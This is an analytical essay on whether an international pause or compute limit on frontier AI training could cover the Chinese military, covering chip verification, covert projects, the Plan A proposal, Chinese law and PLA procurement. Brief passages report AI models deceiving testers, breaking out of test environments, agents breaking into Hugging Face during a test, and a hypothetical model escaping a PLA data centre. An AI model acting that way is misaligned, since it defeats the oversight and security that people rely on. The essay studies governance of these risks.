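At Lantern, the hypothetical developer, a limit that bound the PLA would stop the flagship training run even under a secret military contract, but not the drone or logistics work. It would do little for a government that mainly fears Chinese drones, or cyberattacks that use existing models. It is also an imperfect guard against loss of control because, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a finished model can gain new abilities without a new training run if it has more computing time to reason.

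### Checking chips, sites and workloads

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments could check such a limit. Scher and Thiergart assume that states play a major part in AI development and that any cheater would be a well-resourced state. Their methods therefore have to work against government projects as well as companies.

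Each government would first declare its AI chips and the data centres that hold them. If the limit covered all sites, the declaration would include military and intelligence sites. Scher and Thiergart would check the declarations mainly by following chips through the supply chain, because they doubt that inspectors could reliably find secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, which makes deliveries easier to follow. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several data centres, so the size of any one building may reveal little.

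Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Governments could start doing this immediately. A less intrusive method would have each chip respond to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. This could reduce the number of visits to military sites, but the chips would need better protection against tampering, since anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

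Some sites would be too small to matter, but inspectors could not safely ignore every small one. A state that wanted to break the limit would have a reason to spread a run across several sites, and Scher and Thiergart think that groups of about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out such a run. Monitoring might therefore have to cover fairly small data centres, probably including more military ones.

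Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting" to check what chips are doing, which a count of chips does not show. A data centre keeps a register of its jobs, and inspectors test whether the register is correct. The operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Checking compliance with such a limit could be demanding. Suppose that a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40% of this capacity. One chip then contributes 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. With an illustrative limit of 10²⁵ operations, a forbidden run would take about 6.9 million chip-hours. Lantern's 50,000 chips provide 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for about 81% of them to rule out a forbidden run in that month. If Lantern could spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the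 year's 438 million chip-hours.

Inspectors could test the register by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both governments trusted, although Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". They also doubt that inspectors could reliably tell from power consumption alone what a chip was doing if a state wanted to disguise its activity.

They are more hopeful about limits on the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links within the group and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from a finished model but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to check the links but would not have to read any code.

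### What inspectors would learn about the military

The strongest objection to the whole approach is that the access a state needs to judge whether its rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. Daley builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that this conflict between transparency and security helps explain why arms control is so rare. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give, they cannot agree on inspections even when both want the limit.

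Some weapons are easier to monitor than others. Daley illustrates this with a comparison from Vaynman and another scholar, Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise from a distance, whereas a fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

Daley places AI computing somewhere between the two. A large training cluster is a visible industrial site that uses a lot of electricity, but it may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. An inspector checking one training run might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected and how heavily they were used. The answers could also show how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites support national security work.

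Military-civil fusion makes this problem worse because it encourages companies and the military to share facilities. An inspector checking the flagship model at Lantern might notice a sudden rise in the PLA's use of the cluster. Beijing would therefore have a reason to keep inspectors out even if Lantern had complied with the limit.

Sending inspectors only summaries would not remove the risk. Daley argues that a series of summaries could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that records of broken or idle chips could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could combine this information with satellite images and hiring data, or store it until it had better AI to analyse it. He describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which makes its rival doubt its compliance and demand more access.

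### Disclosing only whether a state kept the limit

Supporters of a compute limit reply that engineers could separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, a requirement Daley calls "filterability". Inspectors would learn whether a state had stayed within the limit and as little else as possible. The state could also check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on.

One design attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save a snapshot of the chip's memory and compare it with the job the operator declared. Inspectors would receive the result without seeing the model or its data, and an enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

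Researchers have tested only parts of this idea. Daley cites work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. He considers it conjecture that such protection would hold across a whole inspection system against a state adversary. Even perfect protection would cover only the official channel, since intelligence agencies could still combine information from that channel with what they learned elsewhere.

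Other work also treats the technology as unfinished. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which studied confidential oversight of AI work on thousands of advanced chips, describes what states could "eventually" verify. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre and facilities for testing the hardware.

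Verification is harder at military sites because an army would have to let a device that can read its chips' memory into a secure building and be sure that the rival had not tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that is not ready, which supports their judgement that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. At a military site, however, inspections would mean more foreign access, which is what the army would most want to avoid.

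### Looking for undeclared projects

None of these checks would catch a project that a state had never declared. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) treats this as one of three main threats. Scher compares it to the Manhattan Project and describes a covert state programme with very good security and possibly secret data centres.

He lists eight mechanisms against covert projects, and whistleblowers come first. He suggests anonymous channels, financial rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A PLA engineer would still take a far greater risk than an employee of an American company.

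Intelligence agencies could also intercept communications, recruit sources and follow payments for chips or staff. Nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START offer a precedent for writing this into an agreement. They authorised each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring.

Scher also points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections at any facility in a member state, with no right of refusal. An all-sites limit would need this kind of access. But no member has ever requested such an inspection, so the provision gives little indication of how a major power would behave if foreign inspectors arrived at a military base.

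Satellites can help find large sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one data centre in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that company announcements did not always match the activity visible from above. However, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI expects to miss some obscure sites even in the United States, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's cooling capacity, one clue to how much computing it holds, can be wrong by a factor of two. A military site would probably be harder to assess, because nobody would announce it.

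Research would be even harder to detect. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new algorithmic ideas in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight advanced chips to develop, and he knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to find. A secret army institute could therefore make some progress undetected before it had to attempt a large training run. This is why Scher wants restrictions on research as well as on chips. Research restrictions would reach much further into military institutes than a compute limit would.

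Finke based his four-month notice period for leaving the agreement partly on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about that long. A state that built in secret would give its rivals no such warning, so Daley wants checks during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity. If inspectors discover a run only after its developers have finished and copied the model, the warning comes too late.

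Finke assumes an agreement between the NATO countries and China, and his paper lists military AI and the failure of mutual deterrence among the risks they might want to reduce. Governments that signed to reduce those two risks would have little use for a limit that left out their armies.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for joint control of computing power is Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

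Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two governments would ban rapid jumps in capability driven by AI systems that do AI research. Developers would publish what happens in their frontier training centres, and companies in several countries would be able to catch up. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would destroy the computing power built under it. To make this easier, the United States would put new data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China would put its own in Canada.

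*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, says the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. They would then move all of these chips to licensed data centres that each other's auditors could inspect. The essay lists no exemption for armies, so the PLA and the Pentagon would have to carry out their training runs where the other country's auditors could check them.

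Plan A would leave almost no room for a classified frontier programme, because developers would have to publish the research done in frontier training centres. Data centres that serve customers would remain private, so an army might be able to use finished models there without revealing its queries, but the chips would still be counted. The army would also have good reason to keep its most sensitive work out of a data centre next to its rival.

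The main military danger in Plan A comes from undetected chips. The contributor reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and imagines China using the other 1.5% to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that this project would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, is less reassuring. It gives a teammate's median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. That could be more than 1.5% of China's chips. If China held a fifth of the world's computing power, it would be 2.5% of the Chinese total. The writer puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at about 20% in the first ten years, and the chance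 that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades in that time at about 50%. These estimates are all the team's own judgements.

Plan A's openness would also help a secret project. The same writer estimates that covert projects could use 38% of the progress made under the deal if research were fully transparent, 24% if a closed group of auditors passed on only selected findings, and 7% under the tightest security. But tighter security would also reduce the share of information relevant to safety decisions that reaches the outside world, from about 90% under full transparency to 40% under selective disclosure and none under the tightest security.

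Supporters are optimistic about the cost and speed of verification. 80,000 Hours puts the cost at several billion dollars for the initial hardware, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. The contributor expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop, and discloses having recommended grants to organisations working on it. Scher and Thiergart also thought one device could be ready in under two years, but expected most of the methods they studied to need years of research.

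Critics have concentrated on the politics. One critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan details how to make computing power visible but has no procedures for making decisions. Settling a dispute over whether a military project had broken the rules would require such a procedure. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the plan oversimplifies China's motives. The Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to regime security and military modernisation, and foreign control over the chip supply would undermine both. The contributor answers that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. That may be a good reason for Beijing to want a deal, but it does not show that the PLA would admit American auditors.

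### Three possible scopes

Negotiators could apply a compute limit to civilian sites only, to all sites, or to all sites with an allowance for the military. The allowance would let each military keep a fixed number of chips without inspectors examining what they were used for.

| Scope | Military work under the limit | Access for inspectors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian sites only | None at military sites | Company data centres, including those that also serve the military | A large run could continue at a military site |
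| All sites | Every run above the limit | Company, military and intelligence data centres | Inspections could expose military secrets |
| All sites, with a capped military allowance | Every run too large for the allowance | Workloads at most sites, but only a chip count for the allowance | Both sides must trust the count |

Limiting only civilian sites would be the easiest of these options to negotiate. But it would not satisfy people who fear loss of control, because the army could still train the model they want to prevent. It would not fully protect military secrets either, since inspectors would still visit clusters that companies share with the PLA.

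A limit on all sites would deal with the danger directly, but Washington might find it as hard to accept as Beijing would. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing power, would install its platform inside the sealed rooms where US agencies store and analyse classified intelligence. CoreWeave rents the same platform to commercial laboratories. If those rooms held enough chips to matter, such a limit would give Chinese inspectors a reason to ask for access to them.

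Letting each army keep a capped number of unexamined chips could avoid some of these visits, but only if the cap was low. Under the illustrative limit of 10²⁵ operations, a forbidden run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or about 790 chips running all year. An army with fewer unexamined chips than that could not complete a forbidden run on them within a year. That many chips would be plenty for a team like Lantern's, which trains its drone model on a few dozen, but probably far too few to run large models for an entire army. The cap would also have to fall as algorithms improved. If they halved the computing power needed for a given capability, the safe number would drop to about 395, and it would drop further if a secret run could last longer than a year.

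An army might be allowed more chips if the connections between them were limited. A separate group of 128 chips provides about 1.1 million chip-hours in a year, roughly a sixth of what a forbidden run needs. An army could have many such groups for running finished models, as long as it could not link them for training. Scher and Thiergart expect such limits to require only minor changes to existing technology. But inspectors would have to enter the military site to check the links, so the army would still give up some secrecy for the extra chips.

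## Whether a civilian order would reach the army and the security services

To apply one limit to every large training run, Beijing would need an order that bound both army institutes and companies. China's current AI rules do not bind both. They mostly regulate products offered to the public, and Chinese lawmakers tend to leave the armed forces to the Central Military Commission. The government has legal ways to bind both, but the ministries that regulate AI cannot use them on their own.

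### Rules for services offered to the public

China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Under article 2, they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

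This exclusion does not mention the army, but an army institute that builds a model for its own staff is outside the measures for the same reason as a bank that builds one for its clerks.

Lantern, the hypothetical developer, runs a public chatbot, so it counts as a provider under the measures. It must use lawful data and base models in training, and officials can ask it to explain its training data and algorithms. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, points out that regulators can therefore examine how a company trained its model, even though the duties apply only if it offers a public service. But neither the copy of Lantern's model at the PLA logistics unit nor the drone model is a public service. Zhao adds that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. A developer that released open-weight models and ran no chatbot might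 avoid many of the duties.

The measures would be a poor basis for a pause even against companies. Officials can order a provider to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a breach or the case is serious. But the measures set no ceiling on training and give officials no power to stop a training run because the model is becoming too capable, so a pause would need a new rule.

Seven civilian bodies issued the measures, including the internet regulator, the planning commission, the science and industry ministries, and the police ministry. The Ministry of State Security and the Central Military Commission were not among them. If the same group drafted a pause, the police would help write the rules for their own AI work.

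### The clauses that leave the military to its own commission

Two broader laws deal with the military explicitly. Under article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law (as numbered since an amendment took effect on 1 January 2026), the Central Military Commission "shall separately regulate" the protection of military networks, in CSET's translation. Article 54 of the Data Security Law gives the commission the same task for military data.

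Under the Chinese text of article 54, the commission writes the military's rules but is supposed to base them on the civilian statute. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a translation by a Stanford University project, differs slightly and has the commission act "according to provisions separate from this Law". The Chinese phrase, 依据本法另行制定, is closer to "formulate separately, on the basis of this law".

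Both clauses are about protecting networks and data from attacks and leaks. They don't cover model training, so neither would exempt a military training run from a pause. They matter more as a precedent, because Chinese lawmakers have twice written general rules for a digital technology and left the military part to the commission. Anyone drafting a pause could copy that sentence, which would exempt the military without explicitly saying so.

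The same laws treat the security services differently from the army. Article 78 of the Cybersecurity Law requires networks that hold state secrets to follow both that law and secrecy rules, so the Ministry of State Security has no exemption like the army's. But if a state agency neglects its duties on a government network, article 72 has the agency's own superiors, or "the relevant agency", order a correction. The Data Security Law also makes the police and the state security organs regulators of data security within their own fields. A pause built on this model would legally apply to the security services, but would rely heavily on them to supervise themselves.

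The 2026 amendment also put AI into the Cybersecurity Law for the first time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* that the new provision commits the state to supporting AI research, building computing infrastructure, and improving ethics rules and risk monitoring. Officials could cite the part about risk to defend a pause, but most of the provision supports AI development.

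### One order and the bodies that could issue it

Suppose Beijing issues this order: "For twelve months, no organisation in China may carry out a training run above 10²⁵ operations." The wording doesn't distinguish between organisations by ownership or exempt any of them, but who has to obey it would still depend on which body in Beijing issued it.

| Issued by | Companies | Security ministries | PLA | Would outsiders see the text? |
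|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group of ministries | Yes | Doubtful | No | Probably |
| The State Council | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The State Council, with a separate military order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps only the civilian half |
| The legislature, as a law | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a clause leaves the military to the commission | Yes |
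| The Party leadership, as an internal decision | Yes, through officials | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

Several ministries could issue the order together, as they did with the Interim Measures. Lantern would have to stop its flagship run, and other companies and universities would have to stop theirs. But the ministries do not command the PLA, and they would struggle to impose the order on the Ministry of State Security because it is also a ministry.

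**The State Council.** The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) allows the State Council to make administrative regulations, which the premier signs, to carry out laws and to exercise its own constitutional powers. Such a regulation would bind both security ministries because they belong to the State Council.

A civilian order might also reach the state-owned arms industry. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), the State Council leads and administers defence research and production, working with the Central Military Commission. The commission alone commands the armed forces, and it decides what weapons and equipment they have. An army institute that trained a model on its own computers would therefore be outside the premier's authority.

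It is less obvious whether the order would reach a military contractor. If the PLA secretly paid Lantern to finish its flagship run, the regulation would still apply, because Lantern would be a company carrying out a forbidden run, whoever the customer was. The PLA could get around this by renting Lantern's chips and bringing its own engineers, since the order as worded does not forbid renting out chips. Adding a sentence that forbids companies to supply computing power for any run above the limit could close much of this gap. The premier would need no authority over the army to issue it, because it would bind only the company.

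Article 77 of the Legislation Law allows the premier and the chairman of the Central Military Commission to sign a joint regulation if it concerns "national defense development". They already use such regulations. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules for military recruitment* (2023) reports that the State Council and the commission jointly released a 74-article set of rules on conscription and recruitment.

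A joint regulation is the clearest way for the executive to bind companies, the security ministries and the PLA with one text. Lawyers might object that halting commercial chatbots is not a defence matter in the way that conscription is. The drafters could answer that the two bodies issuing it also jointly lead defence research, which would include large military training runs. The regulation could still exempt the military, though, and the army's own representatives would help write it.

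The Central Military Commission can make military regulations and issue orders by itself. In January 2024 Xi, as its chairman, signed an order issuing 85 articles of revised regulations on how the armed forces make their own rules, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military legislation* (2024). Beijing could pair a State Council regulation with a matching order to the troops. That order would also cover the People's Armed Police, an internal security force that answers to the commission, not the police ministry, according to the Asia Society.

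If the two texts matched, they would have the same effect inside China as a joint regulation. But the State Council must publish its regulations in its gazette, on a government website and in national newspapers, whereas the article that lets the commission issue orders does not mention publication. A foreign government might therefore be able to read the civilian half of the pause but have to take the military half on trust.

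The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the full annual sessions, could pass the order as a law by a simple majority. This would formally be the strongest text, because the commission must follow the law when it makes military regulations. It would also probably be slow, because the committee normally publishes a draft and takes comments for at least 30 days. A law would also be an obvious place for another clause like article 79, and the commission could easily ask for one because it can submit bills to the committee itself.

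The Party leadership could order everyone to stop. The Party and the state formally have separate Central Military Commissions, but the Asia Society describes them as identical, and Xi chairs both. His instruction would reach generals, ministers and the heads of the security services without any of the legal steps above.

A decision like this would probably still produce a public text for companies to follow. Party bodies already help write civilian law. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the office of a Party commission on cyberspace as one of the two main drafters of the recent amendment. But the Party could also use an internal instruction to excuse the army from a law that appeared to cover it, and outsiders might not be able to tell from the published text.

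Xi could therefore bind the army by several routes if he wanted to. The choice would mainly affect what foreign governments could learn. They would learn the most from a joint regulation with no exemption, because it would show publicly that Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, had limited his own forces. They would learn nothing about the PLA from an order issued by the ministries.

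### What companies owe the state

An order to stop training would not cancel companies' existing duties to the state, which Americans often describe as total. In a parenthetical aside in his Hudson Institute essay, Herman claims that the PLA automatically owns every civilian advance, but he names no law. His own examples count against the claim. He describes joint laboratories that Chinese universities set up with the military, including one at Tsinghua University. The army would have less need for these laboratories if it already owned every civilian advance.

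The National Defence Law imposes a broad duty on companies. Under article 7, all companies "shall support and participate in accordance with the law in national defense development". Under article 11, anyone who refuses to fulfil their defence obligations is legally liable. But the phrase "in accordance with the law" means another rule has to define what a company must do. Neither article gives the PLA ownership of a company's models, code or chips.

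The Data Security Law is more specific. Article 35 requires companies to cooperate when the police or the state security organs need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. Officials must first complete "strict approval procedures". The law defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form. A model's parameters are a large file of numbers, so they probably qualify, although the law does not mention them.

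If that reading is right, the Ministry of State Security could demand a copy of Lantern's newest model. A company that refused would face a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, and the managers responsible could each face one of up to 100,000. A developer with 50,000 advanced chips could easily afford these fines, but would have far more to fear from angering the ministry.

Article 35 does not mention the PLA. Under this law, the security services have a clearer peacetime claim on a company's model than the army does. This is the reverse of the usual American view, in which the army takes what it wants from companies.

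War or a national emergency could change the position. The Standing Committee decides on full or partial mobilisation, the president issues the order and the State Council runs the economic side. China has separate laws on defence mobilisation and on intelligence work, and the claim about automatic ownership would need a basis in one of them. A broad power to requisition property would not be enough, because an official would have to decide to use it on a particular occasion and for particular property, whereas automatic ownership would need no decision.

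During a pause, the security services could probably still use these duties to collect copies of finished models, including any that Lantern had trained but not released when the pause began. But the duties require help only in accordance with the law, so they would be a weak reason for ordering Lantern to start a training run that a valid regulation forbade. To get new frontier models from the companies, the army would need an exemption or a private instruction from the Party.

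### The dangers that Chinese regulators recognise

Chinese technical bodies now write about several of the dangers that lead people elsewhere to call for a pause. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, produced the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. According to Zhao, the framework lists recursive self-improvement (an AI system making itself more capable), models that deceive the people testing them, and models that break out of test environments. The committee asks developers to check safety during training as well as before release.

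The framework is guidance, and Zhao notes that it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to watch a model while a company trains it. Amodei proposed such a right for American laboratories in September 2026. TC260 also issued a guide to using AI agents safely in July 2026 and asked for comments in September on another about building them, but neither is a mandatory standard.

The framework's reasoning applies as much to army models as to commercial ones, but a civilian standards committee cannot require even companies to follow its advice, and it would have less influence over a military institute.

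Beijing could at least use the framework's terms to write a future limit. A regulation could require developers to stop a run if the model began to improve itself or deceived its testers. China currently has no such rule, and its diplomats have not said whether they would support one. When Reuters asked the foreign ministry about Amodei's plan on 14 September, the spokesman objected to threat narratives and "vicious competition". Zhao reads this as a reply to how Amodei framed the plan. On that reading, Beijing's view of any particular mechanism remains open.

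### Beijing's position on military AI

For military systems, Beijing uses a different phrase, "human-centered military artificial intelligence". Li Chijiang, the arms control official, explained it at the summit in Spain, where he also promised to press ahead with military AI. According to the ministry's account, which Geopolitechs translated, he called on all countries to abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and to keep weapon systems under human control at all times. He wanted governments to manage military AI in tiers, balancing security controls against technological development, and the United Nations to help set the rules. He also said China would be open about its policy.

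These commitments are about how an army uses AI. A general who personally approved every strike would satisfy the demand for human control, regardless of the size or training cost of the model that advised him. Openness about policy also doesn't require letting anyone inspect a data centre. Li evidently saw no conflict between these commitments and his promise.

Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed a declaration on responsible military use of AI, but China and the United States did not. The ministry's account gives no reason. Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, suggested that China found phrases such as "responsible use" too vague and thought the text would favour countries that already led in the technology. He wrote that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems. He also thought both governments worried about verification,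 since each would fear the other might sign and then not comply.

Jin was not speaking for the government, but if he is right about its motives, Beijing would find a limit on military AI training much harder to accept than a rule about human control. A country that is catching up gives up little by keeping a human in charge of its weapons, but it would have to abandon the effort to catch up if it stopped training better models.

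Chinese scholars who favour cooperation with Washington are also cautious about military subjects. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a Tsinghua University collection, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) want the two countries to talk about AI accidents, cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. On military matters, Sun Chenghao advises building on principles that the governments already share, "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation", citing distrust and the difficulty of verification.

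Sun has in mind the narrow principle that Xi and President Biden agreed on in November 2024, that humans should always control nuclear weapons. He would invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same rule, and would consider extending it to other strategic weapons. He rejects a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems as unrealistic, and he does not propose a cap on the models that armies train.

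### The dialogue of September and the understanding of November

The two governments' own talks in 2026 were similar. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would cover the technology's risks and benefits. It was unclear which incidents the two sides would report through the planned channel, or what they would have to tell each other.

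Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several kinds of incident that the channel could handle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. In July, agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include both accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks, and would want any threat to nuclear command systems reported quickly to the two leaders.

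Like Chinese AI law, the channel could leave out the army. Triolo says that each government would first need a domestic system that obliges major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. An army institute is not a company, so if a model escaped from a PLA data centre, officials running the channel in Beijing might not hear of it unless the Central Military Commission had ordered its units to report. The commission would be reluctant to tell Washington what had gone wrong in a secret project, though it might have no choice if the model reached American networks. The American armed forces would have similar reasons to stay silent.

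Expectations were low from the start. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their relationship. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about risk, including what each country could do within its own system.

The presidents went a little further in Shenzhen in November, if Bessent's account is correct. He described an understanding on human involvement on television, but VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contains it, so its scope is uncertain. One report of his remarks limits it to the start of major military operations. VOA reported him as saying that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which would cover thousands of small choices during a battle.

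It would also have had to define involvement, since an officer with five seconds to approve a computer's plan would be involved in the decision but have little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure in wartime could come to rely on AI's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

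Neither the September arrangements nor the November understanding limits the models that either army may train. A PLA institute could secretly begin a training run ten times the size of Lantern's flagship on its own chips. Beijing would not have to notify Washington unless something went wrong, and it could say it had kept its word as long as officers stayed involved in decisions informed by the finished model.

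## What the military takes from commercial laboratories

Chinese law does not automatically give the military a company's models, so the PLA has to get them some other way. A civilian pause would cut off some kinds of supply but not others.

### Three ways to get a model

The simplest way is to download an open-weight model. The developer receives no money and may never find out.

A PLA unit can also buy from a reseller or an integrator, a company that builds a working system around somebody else's model. Its contract is then with the seller, not the laboratory that trained the model. If the integrator downloaded the model, the laboratory may again know nothing about the sale.

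A laboratory can also work directly for the PLA. It might adapt a model to military data, supply an unreleased model, or send engineers to a base. Lantern, the hypothetical developer, does this kind of work when its team adapts a model for the logistics unit.

A pause that barred laboratories from military work would end only their direct help to the military. Integrators could continue their military work unless the pause also covered them.

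An organisation can rely on a downloaded model without dealing with its developer, as two American companies have done. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the rental platform Airbnb told congressional investigators that it ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States to help with customer support. Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash both said that they had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. A PLA unit's request for Qwen in a tender is therefore not evidence that Alibaba deals with the unit.

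### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

The broadest evidence on suppliers is in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), which covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Award notices are better evidence than requests because they show that the military chose a supplier, not just that it wanted something.

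According to CSET's executive summary of the study, 1,560 organisations won at least one of these contracts. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, and used public information to sort them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and nontraditional vendors, which are firms that report no state ownership.

Close to three-quarters of the 338 organisations were nontraditional vendors. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most awards were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The state-owned enterprises that won the most contracts were the big electronics, aerospace and weapons groups that have supplied the PLA for decades.

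These results are compatible because there are many private suppliers and each wins few contracts. Three-quarters of 338 is about 250 firms, which won 764 contracts, or roughly three each.

The researchers did not classify the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract, which made up 78% of all winners. If most of these were private firms trying out the military market, the private share of suppliers would be higher than the study suggests. The figures also count contracts rather than their value, so a small software order counts as much as a fleet of drones.

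"AI-related" covers a wide range of goods and services. Defense One (2025) describes JOUAV, which markets vertical-takeoff drones and software that combines data from thermal sensors. A fishing crew with no military training could use them to find other ships at night. South China Morning Post's *China’s growing civilian defence AI ties will challenge US, report says* mentions a Chengdu drone maker that sold the PLA a full combat system, and a leading Beijing university that took on work to improve how drones coordinate and find targets. A satellite navigation firm won contracts for virtual drone training and for displaying marine data.

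None of these suppliers is a frontier laboratory. The study is therefore good evidence that the PLA buys AI from private companies, but much weaker evidence that it buys from the companies a civilian pause would stop. McFaul told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks that CSET republished, that the range of technologies in the data "speaks to our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization". He was talking about American policy, but a Chinese order aimed only at frontier training would face the same difficulty.

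The private category is also imprecise, because it relies on what firms disclose about themselves. WireScreen (2026), a company that sells ownership data, found that 18 government bodies together held 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company. The national pension fund had the largest stake, at 7.4%. All 18 had invested through funds or partnerships, so none appeared on the direct share register. A firm with shareholders like these could truthfully list no state owner on its website and count as a nontraditional vendor. However, a pension fund's stake does not give the army control of a company.

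### Whether the contracts prove that fusion worked

CSET considers it unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern in the 764 private contracts, so they do not prove that the strategy has succeeded. CSET suggests only that China may "to some degree" have brought competition into an inefficient defence sector.

The data cover only two years, both long after Xi made fusion a national strategy, and there is no earlier count to show whether private firms used to win less military business. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were also founded after 2010, so many of them did not exist when the old state suppliers had no competition.

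Private companies do much of China's AI work, so an army that started buying AI in quantity would end up buying from them even without a national strategy. To attribute private suppliers' gains to fusion, researchers would have to show that these suppliers gained more than they would have without it, perhaps by comparing provinces that opened their defence markets early with provinces that opened them late. CSET also finds that smaller and newer vendors still face barriers, which suggests that the reform is unfinished.

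The reason private firms supply the PLA matters less for a civilian pause than for judging Xi's policy. If they do it because the PLA pays them, they would probably continue even if Beijing abandoned military-civil fusion. If a rival asked China to renounce the strategy as part of a pause, Beijing might issue a statement doing so without any change in the contracts.

### Requests that name a commercial model

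DeepSeek, the laboratory named most often in this debate, released the model that made it famous after the period covered by the 2025 study. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* came out in February 2026, but the thousands of requests it draws on also stop at the end of 2024, before that release.

In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick published an article that drew on three years of PLA documents. They found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese developers.

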